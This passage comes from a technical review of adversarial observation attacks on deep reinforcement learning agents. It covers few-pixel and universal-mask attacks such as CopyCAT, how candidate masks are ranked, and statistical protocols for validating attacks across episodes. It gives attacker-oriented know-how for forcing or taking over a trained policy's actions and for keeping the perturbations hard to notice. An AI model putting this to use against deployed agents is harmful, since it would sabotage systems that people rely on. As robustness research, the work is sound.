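Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, tested this with an attack that changes very few pixels. They attacked four trained policies on six Atari games, with access only to each policy's input and action probabilities. One pixel is about 0.01% of a frame, and in most of the games four pixels or fewer were enough. The brightness of each changed pixel may still change a lot, so a limit on the number of pixels isn't comparable with the ε used elsewhere.

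Without gradients, the attacker uses a genetic search. Each candidate specifies which pixels to change and how. The search keeps a population of ten candidates and forms new ones by combining and randomly altering the better candidates. It stops when a candidate succeeds or after 400 evaluations.

There are about 10¹⁴ ways to choose four pixels from an 84 by 84 frame, even before choosing their values, so 400 evaluations cover almost none of them. The search can succeed only if many choices work or if the early candidates lead it to good ones, which makes the initial population important.

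Qu and colleagues compared a random initial population with one based on the solution for the previous attacked frame, using ten runs of each. When the attacker started from the previous solution, it sometimes needed no search, because that solution also worked on the new frame. The perturbation then briefly acted as a fixed mask, like the perturbations that Kos and Song reused in Pong.

A follow-up paper, *Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Qu, Ong and Gupta, 2021), compared three ways of reusing earlier solutions. One takes them from an earlier frame, and the other two use random projections or principal components, both standard ways of compressing data. The methods differ in how much computation they need and how strong an attack they produce, but they often cut the time needed to find a perturbation to almost nothing.

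Gradient attacks can use warm starts too. *CIVA* describes each perturbation by 32 numbers, one for each of its shared directions. For each new frame, the attacker starts from the previous frame's numbers, takes eight gradient steps, and then mixes the result with the old numbers:

new numbers = 0.75 × previous numbers + 0.25 × search result.

With the mixing, the influence of any one frame's search falls to about 10% after eight more frames. This keeps the perturbation from flickering and barely weakens the attack. Without the mixing, the return in the walking task fell by 26.8% instead of 26.1%, but the perturbation changed almost three times as much from frame to frame. None of *CIVA*'s tests removes only the warm start, so we can't tell from them how much it contributes.

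He, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* that attacks guided by future rewards produce perturbations too weakly connected to earlier ones. Their attack generates each perturbation from the current state and the history, using a transformer, a network that learns how to weigh information from different earlier moments.

### Speed or variety

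The best start depends mainly on how much time the attacker has and whether it needs one perturbation or many:

| Start | Speed | Variety of results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | fast if the gradient there is useful, but MAD can't start without noise | none, unless the data or the steps are random |
| Random | each restart costs another full search | usually the greatest, though runs may find the same optimum |
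| Warm | often few steps or none | usually low, because the search stays near the old solution |

A warm start can also keep the attacker at a poor local optimum. In the one-input example, a search that has reached −0.1 would stay there if the next frame were similar, although +0.1 is twice as good. An occasional random restart might let the attacker find the better solution.

An attacker has little time for restarts during play. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues argue that some existing attacks are too slow to fool a policy in real time. In Pong, they measured about 1.3 milliseconds per gradient step and about 16 milliseconds between frames, which leaves time for roughly 12 steps. The attacker could use these for four random starts of three steps each, or for one warm start of 12 steps from the previous frame's perturbation. The warm start is probably better when frames change slowly.

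Fixed masks don't have this limit, because the attacker computes them before the game. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues took 36 seconds to compute a UAP-S mask and 138 seconds to compute a UAP-O mask, so 100 runs one after another would take one hour for UAP-S and almost four for UAP-O. The attacker has to do this only once for each policy and can run the searches in parallel, so many random starts are practical.

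## How are candidate masks ranked?

An attacker who has built 100 masks for the same action has to pick one. An attacker with the policy's weights may not need this step, as in the white-box version of CopyCAT, which trains and uses one mask per action. In the black-box version, the attacker builds the masks on surrogates and can't tell in advance which will work on the policy under attack, so Hussenot and colleagues add a selection step. Their attacker has several surrogates trained with the same algorithm as the policy and can query the policy, but can't read its weights.

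### Training against mixtures of surrogates

Kos and Song had earlier attacked several surrogates at once by averaging their predictions. Hussenot and colleagues want masks that work on any weighted mixture of the surrogates. For each action a, they look for the mask δₐ that maximises

E[log Σₚ wₚ πₚ(a | f(oₜ + δₐ, o₁:ₜ₋₁)) − α‖δₐ‖₂], subject to ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε,

where πₚ is surrogate number p and the weights wₚ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. (The paper again prints a plus sign in front of the penalty.) Because the weights vary during training, the mixture may be almost entirely one surrogate at one moment and an even blend at the next.

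Random weights raise the loss for a mask that fails on one surrogate, but only slightly. Suppose a mask makes three of four surrogates almost certain to take the target action, while the fourth takes it with probability 0.01. The loss, which is minus the logarithm of the target action's probability under the mixture, is 0.28 with equal weights and averages 0.33 with random ones. It would be 1.15 if the attacker computed the loss for each surrogate separately and averaged the four results. A mask that fails on one surrogate can therefore still do well in training, so there is good reason to check the candidates on the policy itself.

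For each action, the attacker trains 100 masks that differ only in their random seed, each for 100 passes through the recorded observations.

### Competition accuracy

To test a mask, the attacker takes four consecutive observations from the recordings, adds randomly chosen candidate masks to the first three and the mask under test to the last, and submits the resulting state to the policy. The mask passes if the policy takes the action the mask is meant to force. Hussenot and colleagues call the share of tests a mask passes its competition accuracy. For each action, they keep the mask with the highest competition accuracy.

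Training leaves the first three observations clean, but during an attack the agent's memory soon contains only masked frames, so the ranking tests mask these observations too. Otherwise, a mask that works only when the earlier frames are clean could go unnoticed. Suppose a policy sees two frames and fires when a certain pixel is at least 0.05 brighter in the newest frame than in the previous one. A mask that brightens this pixel by 0.1 makes the agent fire at the first attacked step, and would get a perfect score in tests with a clean history. But if the attacker uses the same mask again at the next step, it brightens the pixel equally in both frames, so the agent doesn't fire.

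In the 2019 version of CopyCAT, Hussenot and colleagues used random noise on the stored frames to stand in for the masks of earlier steps. The masks already exist by the selection stage, so the attacker can test with them instead of noise.

### The test in Air Raid

Hussenot and colleagues tried the black-box attack in one game, Air Raid. They attacked a DQN agent, using four DQN agents as surrogates and a Rainbow agent as the target policy, and tested each set of selected masks in 80 new episodes. The attack was effective, but less so than the version that uses the policy's weights. They call the results preliminary. They don't report how well a randomly chosen candidate would have done, so we can't tell from this test how much the selection contributed.

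The attacker in this test also had a lot of prior knowledge, since all four surrogates were trained with the same algorithm and on the same game as the policy under attack. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of prior knowledge, such as access to the target's training data or knowing how many classes it distinguishes, inflates the results of universal attacks on image classifiers.

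Four similar surrogates may not be the best choice for CopyCAT. For image classifiers, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares attackers who can use only ordinary surrogates with attackers who can also choose surrogates trained to resist attacks. The wider choice made the expected loss of accuracy 3.73 times as large on CIFAR10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet. If the same holds for policies, a more varied set of surrogates might help CopyCAT more than a better way of ranking its masks.

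### Different criteria pick different masks

Competition accuracy is a success rate, but an attacker could rank masks by other measures. An invented game shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The agent can go left or right and always prefers right, and the attacker wants to lower its score by forcing it left at every step. In five of the ten test states, going left is a serious mistake, with a Q-value of 0 instead of 10. In the other five, it is a slight mistake, with a Q-value of 9 instead of 10.

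The attacker has three candidates:

- With mask A, the probability of left is 0.98 in all five slight states and one serious state, and 0.45 in the other four serious states.
- With mask B, it is 0.6 in nine states and 0.4 in one serious state.
- With mask C, it is 0.9 in the serious states and 0.1 in the slight ones.

The agent takes whichever action is more probable. The first three rows of the table follow from these numbers, while the returns and lengths are made up:

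| Criterion | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C | Best to worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average probability of left | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | A, B, C |
| Attack success rate | 60% | 90% | 50% | B, A, C |
| Average Q-value of the action taken | 8.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | C, B, A |
| Return over whole episodes | 400 | 120 | 200 | B, C, A |
| Euclidean length | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | C, A, B |

Mask A has the highest average probability because it raises the probability of going left to almost 1 in six states. This inflates the average without changing the agent's behavior, since the agent goes left just as reliably at 0.6 as at 0.98. The attacker can reduce this distortion by dividing the network's outputs by a small number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. Hussenot and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 in the 2019 version to bring the probabilities closer to the agent's actual choices.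 Here, that temperature would change the averages to about 0.65 for A, 0.89 for B and 0.50 for C, which ranks the masks in the same order as their success rates.

Mask C has the lowest Q-value because it takes effect exactly where going left does the most harm. Mask B still lowers the return more in this example, because the many slight mistakes it causes add up over an episode. The Q-values don't capture this buildup, as in the delivery-robot example.

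Length works better as a limit or a tie-breaker than as the only criterion, because the shortest possible mask changes nothing. Hussenot and colleagues report the length of the longest mask in a set. This makes sense if the attacker wants to avoid detection, because one noticeable mask may expose the attack.

The right way to rank masks depends on what the attacker wants. Ranking them by the harm they do doesn't help an attacker who wants the agent to behave like a Rainbow agent. Ranking by success rate, the share of actions a mask forces, makes sense for finding the best candidate, but even that mask may not bring the agent up to Rainbow's return. In the white-box tests, forcing 85% of the actions wasn't enough.

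Return is closest to what most attackers care about, but it also takes the most resources to measure. Zhang and colleagues used it to choose the penalty weight for the newly trained critic in their attack on simulated robots. Return is harder to use with CopyCAT's masks. A mask that forces "left" when the attacker wants that action has no return of its own, because the attack's return also depends on the masks for the other actions.

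### Sampling perturbations and ranking them by value

Pattanaik and colleagues rank perturbations by the value of the action they cause. They do this anew at every state instead of once for a fixed mask. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the simplest version works as follows:

1. Draw n random perturbations within the limit and add each one to the current state s.
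2. For each perturbed state, find the action a′ that the agent would take there.
3. Look up Q(s, a′), the value of that action in the true state.
4. Show the agent the perturbed state that leads to the lowest value.

Before using a perturbation, the attacker thus knows which action it will cause and how bad that action is, at least according to the agent's own estimates. The one-step attack of Huang and colleagues does not check either.

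A second version uses the gradient to choose a direction that makes the worst action more likely, then draws random step lengths in that direction and ranks the results in the same way. For comparison, Pattanaik and colleagues also took the same number of successive gradient steps and used the final state without ranking any candidates.

They tested these attacks on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and getting an underpowered car up a hill. The agents used double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. The gradient attack with ranking did the most damage, followed by random sampling with ranking. Both were more damaging than the repeated gradient steps and the attack of Huang and colleagues.

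The ranking probably explains part of the advantage over repeated steps, because a sequence of steps can pass through a good perturbation and end at a worse one. Keeping the best state from the sequence might remove that advantage, but Pattanaik and colleagues didn't test this.

Random sampling worked well because these tasks have very few inputs. In the two-input policy with Q₁ = 2x₁ and Q₂ = x₂, a random perturbation with ε = 0.1 has a 1/16 chance of changing the action at (0.5, 0.8). With 100 samples, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%. But in an Atari frame, random changes mostly cancel out. If all the pixels are equally sensitive, the chance that one sample has even a tenth of the largest possible effect is far below one in a trillion. Ranking doesn't help when all 100 candidates are useless, so for images an attacker has to compute good candidates first, as CopyCAT does.

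### Ranking without querying the target

Querying the policy under attack may reveal the attacker. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, study how to rank candidates without any queries. They work with image classifiers and untargeted attacks. The attacker treats the unknown classifier as a random draw from the set F of all classifiers that fit what the attacker knows about it. The expected transferability of a perturbed image x′ with the correct label y is then

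S(x′) = P(f(x′) ≠ y), with f drawn at random from F.

The attacker can estimate S by counting how many surrogates the image fools. With few surrogates, this leaves many ties. If there are ten surrogates and 1,000 images fool all of them, the count gives the attacker no way to choose the best 100. Levy and colleagues therefore average the surrogates' confidence instead:

S(x′) ≈ average over the surrogates of (1 − probability of the correct label).

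In one test, the surrogate used to build the images had the same design and training data as the classifier under attack. The attack fooled the surrogate on 98% of images but the other classifier on only about 20%. When three more surrogates were used to rank the images, ranking by their confidence gave better picks than counting how many of them each image fooled, especially when the attacker wanted only a few images.

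Levy and colleagues measure a ranking by "transferability at k", the success rate of its top k candidates on the classifier under attack. In their main experiments, they built the images with one surrogate and ranked them with three others of different designs. For example, 35.5% of the ImageNet images built on one network, ResNet18, also fooled another, DenseNet121. The rate was 99% among the top 5% of images by rank and 91% among the top 20%.

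These large gains come from choosing which images to attack, and some images are easy to make almost any network misclassify. An attacker who needs to force a particular action in every state can't choose only the easy states. Levy and colleagues also ran an experiment more relevant to CopyCAT, in which they kept the image fixed and ranked different perturbations of it. They built 27 perturbations per image with PGD (the results section says 25), varying the random start, step size and number of steps. In many cases, the best-ranked perturbation transferred more often than an average one, but the improvement was modest. It was largest when the surrogate had the same design as the classifier under attack.

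They also combined the two kinds of selection by choosing the best perturbation for each of 100 images and then the top 5% of those images. This raised the average success rate from at most 30% to at least 70%. But the top 5% is only five images, so a single image changes that result by 20 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about whether transfer is predictable. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which Katzir and Elovici found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a specific example will fool an unseen model. A ranking can still greatly raise the average success rate of the chosen examples, even if the outcome of any one example remains uncertain. Transfer should be easier to predict for a mask than for a single image, because a mask's score is already an average over many states.

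CopyCAT's attacker could use Levy and colleagues' approach by building the masks on three surrogates and ranking them on the fourth. The Air Raid test used all four surrogates to build the masks, which left none for an independent ranking.

### Best of 100, or the first that is good enough

CopyCAT keeps the best of a fixed number of candidates. An attacker could instead set a threshold, test each mask as soon as it is ready, and stop at the first one that passes. FLARE also uses thresholds to accept masks.

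Suppose the true success rates of candidates are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, and the attacker can measure them exactly. The best of 100 masks will have a success rate of about 89.6% on average. If the attacker instead accepts the first mask that reaches 85%, one candidate in eight passes, so the attacker needs eight on average, and the accepted mask has an average success rate of 87.5%. Choosing the best of 100 therefore raises the average success rate by about two percentage points but requires about twelve times as many masks.

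Whether that is worth the effort depends on the task. Over 1,000 steps, the better mask would miss about 104 times instead of 125, which matters little if the attacker only wants to lower the score. If a takeover requires 99% success, neither mask is good enough. In that case, a threshold is more useful than keeping the best of 100, which always selects a mask, however poor. An attacker who sets the threshold at 99% will find that no candidate passes and can change the method or the norm bound. However, a search with a threshold needs a maximum number of attempts, or it might never end.

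The attacker can combine the two rules by keeping the highest-scoring of 100 candidate masks only if its score passes a threshold. Because the scores are noisy, the selected mask's score will tend to be too high under either rule.

### What the ranking costs

Hussenot and colleagues don't say how many states they used to test each mask. With 1,000 states, 100 masks per action and six actions, the ranking would need

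100 × 6 × 1,000 = 600,000 queries.

For a mask with a success rate of 90%, a score from 1,000 independent tests has a standard error of about one percentage point, compared with about three points for 100 tests. A one-point error is small enough to separate good masks from mediocre ones, but too large to identify the best of several nearly equal ones.

If the attacker has a copy of the policy that accepts any input, 600,000 queries take little computation. Training the masks takes far more. With the 10,000 observations and batches of eight that CopyCAT uses in the white-box case, 100 passes over the observations take 125,000 gradient steps per mask. For 600 masks, that is 75 million steps, each involving all four surrogates. Schott and colleagues estimate that preparing a universal perturbation takes tens to thousands of passes through the network, which is far too low for this version of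 CopyCAT.

Queries are a bigger problem if the attacker can reach the policy only while it is playing. The attacker could add a random candidate mask to every frame, so that each decision from the fourth onwards tests one mask with the previous three still in memory. At 15 decisions per second, 600,000 tests would take about 11 hours, or 22 episodes of the maximum length. The agent would play strangely the whole time, and its owner would probably notice.

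The attacker can save most of these queries by dropping weak candidates early. For each action, the attacker could test all 100 masks on 50 states, the best 25 on another 200 and the best five on another 1,000. Each round takes 5,000 queries per action, so the total for six actions is 90,000 instead of 600,000. However, a good mask could score poorly on the first 50 states by chance and be dropped. Ranking the masks on a spare surrogate first would reduce queries further.

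### Chosen one by one, used together

Competition accuracy measures how well each mask does against a random mixture of candidates, most of which the attacker later discards. In the actual attack, the stored frames contain only the selected masks, in an order that depends on the target policy. A mask that does well in the competition may therefore do badly alongside the other selected masks.

Random tests can miss masks that fail when an action is repeated. For the policy that fires when a pixel suddenly gets brighter, suppose every candidate for "fire" brightens this pixel by 0.1 and the candidates for the other five actions don't change it. In a random test, the previous frame has a "fire" mask only one time in six, so each "fire" candidate scores about 83%. But when the target policy fires several times in a row, every shot after the first fails because the pixel is already brighter. The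 attacker could find this weakness by drawing the stored masks from the target policy's actual sequences of actions instead of at random.

With 100 candidates for each of six actions, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible sets of masks, which is too many to test. A method that needs fewer queries is to select the masks as before and then run the competition again with only the winners on the stored frames. If another candidate now does better for some action, it replaces the old winner, and the attacker repeats this until nothing changes. Each full round takes another 600,000 queries, though the attacker could limit it to the top few candidates for each action. The process may settle on a set that no single replacement improves, even though a different combination would work better. Starting from several sets would reduce this risk, and the attacker could then compare the final sets by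 their return over whole episodes.

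## How is an attack validated across episodes?

A selected mask has forced its action in a sample of test states. The attacker still has to run the finished attack in new episodes to find out whether the complete set of masks can control the agent for an entire episode.

### From steps to episodes

In the white-box tests of CopyCAT, Hussenot and colleagues found that masks with ε = 5 (presumably in grey levels, so about 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale) forced 85% of the agent's actions, but the agent's return never reached that of Rainbow, the target policy. The return did reach Rainbow's when masks forced more than 99% of the actions. Hussenot and colleagues suspect that the agent's behaviour doesn't match the target policy's below some minimum success rate.

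This is partly because long runs of forced actions are rare at 85%. If the misses are independent, the chance of forcing even ten in a row is 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20, compared with 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 at 99%.

Lost moves can't be the whole explanation, though. The emulator's sticky actions replace a quarter of Rainbow's choices with a repeat of the previous action, and Rainbow still scores well. A repeat often does no harm, because good play often repeats an action for several steps. A missed attack is probably worse, because the agent then takes the action it prefers, and it may prefer the same wrong action again at the next step.

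The success rate also doesn't show which steps the attack missed. Suppose five steps decide the outcome of a 100-step episode, and an attack succeeds at 95 of the 100 steps. The attacker has about a 77% chance of controlling all five deciding steps if the misses fall at random, but controls none of them if the misses fall on exactly those steps.

*CIVA* reports an attack that changed an agent's actions but reduced its return only slightly. In a simulated walking task, the MAD attack shifted the agent's action distribution about three quarters as far as a fixed mask did (0.753 against 1.000 on the study's measure). But MAD lowered the return by only 1.8%, compared with 23% for the mask.

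### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose that all 100 candidate masks for an action have a true success rate of 70%, and that the attacker tests each one on 50 independent states. The standard error of a single score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, so some masks will score well above 70% by luck. The best of the 100 will score about 85% on average, although it is no better than the rest. More tests per mask reduce this error, and more candidates increase it:

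| Candidates with a true rate of 70% | Best score, 50 tests each | Best score, 1,000 tests each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 80% | 72% |
| 100 | 85% | 74% |

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for training algorithms. If a researcher tries 100 or 1,000 equally good settings and reports the best result, the reported performance rises with the number of settings even though the algorithm stays the same.

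Reporting only the best of several results has distorted published comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the training algorithm SUNRISE, whose published score for each game was the best from eight settings. The paper applied the same rule to the older algorithm DER, varying a dummy setting that had no effect on training, and found that much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage over DER came from the rule. CURL's published scores were the highest of ten evaluations made during training. DER scored far above CURL when its results were selected the same way.

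Real candidates differ in their true success rates, so selection usually helps. Suppose those rates average 70% with a standard deviation of five points, and the attacker again tests each mask 50 times. The highest-scoring of 100 masks will then score about 90%, and its true rate will average about 78%. That is eight points better than the average mask, but the score overstates the true rate by about 13 points.

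The remedy is to retest the winning candidate in held-out episodes. Luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second, so the new score is right on average. Patterson and colleagues recommend this two-stage approach as a reasonable starting point, but they point out that the second stage can give false confidence because it measures the chosen candidate accurately without showing that the choice was a good one. An attacker whose mask scores 78% in 1,000 held-out episodes has an accurate estimate of that mask's performance, but one of the 99 rejected candidates may be better.

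*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much performance DQN loses from such wrong choices on a set of small control tasks. The researchers used 250 samples per setting to identify the best one, then simulated choosing a setting from only a few samples. With ten samples or fewer, choosing a separate setting for each task lost several times as much performance as choosing one setting for all tasks. An attacker with few test episodes might likewise do better using one value of the length penalty α for all actions than tuning it for each.

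Evaluating the selection method takes more than testing one mask it produced. Agarwal and colleagues argue that running an algorithm N times and keeping the best result is itself an algorithm, and that one winner is the result of a single run of it. To evaluate CopyCAT's best-of-100 rule, a researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure several times, each time building 100 new masks, selecting the best and testing it.

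Patterson and colleagues suggest a substitute that needs less computation: the bootstrap, which draws new samples, with replacement, from the results already in hand. For masks, the researcher would resample each candidate's test results, pick the winner, and repeat this many times to see how much the outcome depends on luck. But the winner's score on that same resample would still be too high, because it is the highest of many noisy averages. Scoring each winner on the roughly 37% of results that its resample left out would fix this.

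### How many episodes are enough?

The 50 test states in the example were independent. Successive states in a game are not, because a mask that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next, which looks almost the same. If the correlation between one step's outcome and the next is ρ, and it fades at a constant rate after that, n successive steps are worth about

n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 steps are worth only about 53. At a success rate of 70%, the misses would then come in runs of about 14 steps, or roughly a second of play. The standard error would be 6.3 points instead of the 1.4 that a simple count of steps suggests. This also applies to competition accuracy if the attacker draws the test states from only a few recordings.

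For this reason, the natural unit for validation is the episode. The attacker decides in advance what counts as a failed episode, for example one in which the agent's return stays above some level. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

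Here is what a perfect record would establish about a single policy in several published designs:

| Test | Policies for each algorithm and game | Episodes per policy | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop study by Hussenot and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 45% |
| Tekgul and Marchal, Atari | 1 | 10 | 26% |
| Tekgul and Marchal, robots | 1 | 50 | 5.8% |
| CopyCAT | 5 | 80 | 3.7% |

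Ten episodes are enough to show that an attack usually works, as when an agent that always wins at Pong starts to lose every game, but far too few to show that the attack almost never fails. More recent work still uses moderate numbers of episodes. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), for example, uses 40 episodes for each of three seeds and each perturbation size in its benchmark of attacks and defences.

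The formula assumes that the episodes vary independently. Tekgul and Marchal used different random seeds for training and evaluation, but they note that Atari episodes don't deviate much from one another. Their results confirm this, since the DQN agent lost all ten Pong games by exactly 20 points under the UAP-O mask with ε = 0.02 (mean score −20.0, standard deviation 0.0). If the games were nearly identical, they amount to little more than one test. CopyCAT's evaluation is stronger in this respect because it uses sticky actions.

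An average can also hide an occasional failure. At ε = 0.01, Tekgul and Marchal report Pong scores of −20.0 ± 3.0 for OSFW, which computes a new mask in every episode, and −19.8 ± 0.4 for UAP-O. Pong scores are whole numbers and can't go below −21, so only one set of ten scores fits the OSFW figures: nine games lost by 21 points and one lost by 11. UAP-O's figures fit eight games lost by 20 and two lost by 19. An attacker who needs a heavy defeat every time should prefer UAP-O, despite its slightly worse average. With one weak result in ten games, the 95% confidence interval for OSFW's true rate of weak results is 0.3% to 44.5%.

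### Intervals instead of single numbers

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range of plausible values with every result. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and measured each run by its average return over 100 episodes. They then drew small sets of these runs to see how much a typical published result depends on luck. The median scores of two sets of runs from the same algorithm could differ by 20%, even with 100 runs in each set. Several published rankings were therefore uncertain, and one was probably wrong.

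The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap over episodes. For each attack, the bootstrap draws whole episodes with replacement from those tested and computes their average return. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Resampling single steps instead would ignore the correlation between steps in the same episode and make the interval too narrow.

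The bootstrap can't account for outcomes that didn't occur in the test. The ten Pong games all ended at −20, so every resample has the same average and the interval has zero width. The 26% upper limit on the failure rate is more informative here.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It suits comparisons of training algorithms because a few extreme scores can't dominate it. It is poorly suited to measuring an attack's reliability, since it would drop the one Pong game in which OSFW did badly and give −21. Another of their tools, the share of results above each possible score, still shows such cases.

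The number of policies matters as much as the number of episodes when a researcher makes a claim about agents in general. CopyCAT's results average 400 episodes per setting, but these come from only five trained agents. Suppose the five agents' average returns under attack have a standard deviation of 300 points. The usual 95% interval, which Bista also gives, is

X̄ ± t · s / √n,

with t = 2.78 for five agents. That is a margin of about 370 points. If a researcher treated all 400 episodes as independent, with a standard deviation of 800, the margin would be about 80, which is far too small for a claim about newly trained agents. An attacker who is interested in only one agent can ignore the differences between agents and count that agent's episodes.

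Even that may be optimistic with so few agents. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for a single game need at least 20 to 30 training runs to be close to 95% reliable, and in many games even 30 were not enough. Pooling results across many games reduced the number needed to between five and ten.

Intervals are especially useful for checking a claimed match between two policies. Hussenot and colleagues leave error bars off their plots of return because Rainbow's return varies greatly with sticky actions, and an agent that copied it perfectly would vary just as much. That is a good reason not to treat the spread as a flaw in the attack, but readers still need to know how precisely the test measured the averages. An interval of −50 to +60 points for the difference between the two average returns would make the match convincing, whereas with an interval of −900 to +1,000, the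 attacked agent might be much worse than Rainbow.

Each additional comparison raises the chance of a misleading result. If a researcher tests 20 attack settings, each with an independent 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 64%. Bista suggests a Bonferroni correction, which here means using 99.75% intervals. The same caution applies to CopyCAT's black-box results. Each plotted point is a different attack with its own 80 episodes, so picking the best point is another selection, and only a further test would give an unbiased score for it.

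### The attack changes what the agent sees

An attack needs to be tested on held-out episodes under attack, not just on held-out recordings of normal play, because it leads the agent into unfamiliar states where the masks may be weaker. Suppose a set of masks succeeds on 99% of familiar states and 70% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the recorded states are unfamiliar, the success rate on recordings is 97.6%. If the agent spends half its time in unfamiliar states when under attack, the success rate drops to 84.5%.

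CopyCAT's masks coped well with this shift, since their success rate of more than 99% comes from live play. The test on untrained agents may have been harder still. An agent with random weights probably sees little beyond the opening of a game, yet masks could make it follow Rainbow's policy. (This assumes that Hussenot and colleagues built these masks from the untrained agents' own recordings, as they did for the trained agents.)

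The shift also affects the baseline to subtract from the success rate. Hussenot and colleagues measure how often the agent and the target policy agree in unattacked episodes. Suppose they agree 40% of the time there and the attack succeeds 90% of the time. Subtracting the two gives 50 points, but if the attack has led the agent to states where the policies would agree 70% of the time without the masks, the masks added only 20 points.

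A researcher can measure the right baseline by running a copy of the agent alongside the attacked one. At every step, the copy receives the same frames without masks, and the researcher records the action it would take. The copy never acts, so it doesn't influence the game.

### Controls

A control is a second test that leaves out the ingredient thought to make the attack work. Tekgul and Marchal used random noise as a control, and Hussenot and colleagues also tried noise in their workshop study. In both cases, the noise did much less harm than the attacks.

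Noise with the same ε as a mask may still have a different Euclidean length. Shuffling the mask's pixels gives a closer match because it removes the pattern but keeps the same values, and therefore the same length by every norm. Shuffling also breaks up smooth areas, so a mirrored or shifted copy of the mask would be a useful additional comparison.

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies a different attack and shows how much a well-matched control can reveal. In its experiments, a "mask" hides legal actions from the agent but leaves its observations unchanged. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning chooses which action to hide in each situation. The agent plays Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards and two rounds of betting, and it averaged +0.05 per hand with all actions available.

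With the learned adversary, the result fell by 2.37 points to −2.32. When Kujur hid actions in the same number of situations, about 65, but chose the situations at random, the result fell by 1.08 points to −1.03. Almost half of the damage therefore comes from losing actions at all, and the rest comes from the adversary's choice of where to hide them. Comparing the attack only with unattacked play would have attributed all of the damage to that choice.

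The learned adversary did more than twice as much damage as a random one that attacked the same number of situations. This is unlikely to be because it picked situations that come up more often, since it interfered with about 66% of the agent's decisions, compared with 76% for the random adversary.

Whether a learned adversary does more damage than random interference can depend on the attack strength. In the smaller game of Kuhn poker, the agent faces only six situations. When the attacker could interfere in one of them, the learned adversary reduced the agent's result to −0.21, while random interference left it at −0.02, the same as without an attack. When the attacker could interfere in four, random interference did more damage than the learned adversary (−0.41 against −0.28). Observation attacks therefore need a random-noise control at every ε, since a mask that clearly beats noise at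 one bound may not at another.

Kujur's experiments also show why researchers should report whether the agent can learn during the attack. The result was −0.58 when the adversary interfered only with a fully trained Leduc agent, and −2.65 when training continued under the attack. The main comparison with random interference was made with training continuing, so it can't be used to judge the −0.58 result. For CopyCAT and similar attacks, the policy should stay fixed in the controls as well.

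An attack that makes an agent copy another policy needs one more control, which none of these studies includes. The researcher runs the target policy without any masks and replaces 15% of its actions with the ones the agent under attack would have chosen. If the return collapses, a 15% miss rate is too high for that game, and a better attack has to miss less often. If the return stays high, the masks must be failing at particularly bad moments, and the attacker should improve them for those states.

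### A validation protocol

Together, these points lead to the following procedure for testing an attack on a trained policy:

1. Define success before the test. For sabotage, this might be a return below a fixed level. For copying, it might be an average return within a stated distance of the target policy's, together with a minimum attack success rate.
2. Set aside three groups of random seeds, one for recording the data that the masks are built from, one for selection and one for the final test. Fix the policy, the masks, ε and α before using the third group. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) warns against comparing a new method on the seeds used to tune it with a baseline on fresh ones, so rival attacks need the same treatment.
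3. Choose the number of episodes from the failure rate to rule out. At 95% confidence, 59 episodes without a failure rule out a rate above 5%, and 299 rule out a rate above 1%. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 episodes for the 5% limit. Check that the episodes really differ, and add sticky actions or random starts if they don't.
4. Run the same number of episodes with no attack, with noise or a shuffled mask, and with a randomly chosen candidate in place of the winner. The last of these shows what the selection gained. If the aim is to copy a policy, run the target policy as well.
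5. At each step, record the target action, the action the agent took, and the action a copy of the agent would have taken without the mask.
6. Report the return of every episode, the number of failures, and an interval for the difference between the attack and each control. Resample whole episodes to compute it. For a claim about a type of agent, repeat the test on separately trained agents, and resample the agents first and then their episodes.
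7. Use the final seeds once. If the result is disappointing and the attacker changes a mask in response, those episodes have become part of the selection, and the new mask needs new ones.

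## Can an attack be built without the policy's weights?

Without the policy's weights, an attacker can't compute the gradient directly, but can still build a perturbation by querying the policy or using a surrogate. The black-box version of CopyCAT does both.

### Estimating the gradient

An attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. The method of finite differences raises pixel i by a small step δ, lowers it by the same step, and compares the losses:

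∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ [L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ)] / 2δ,

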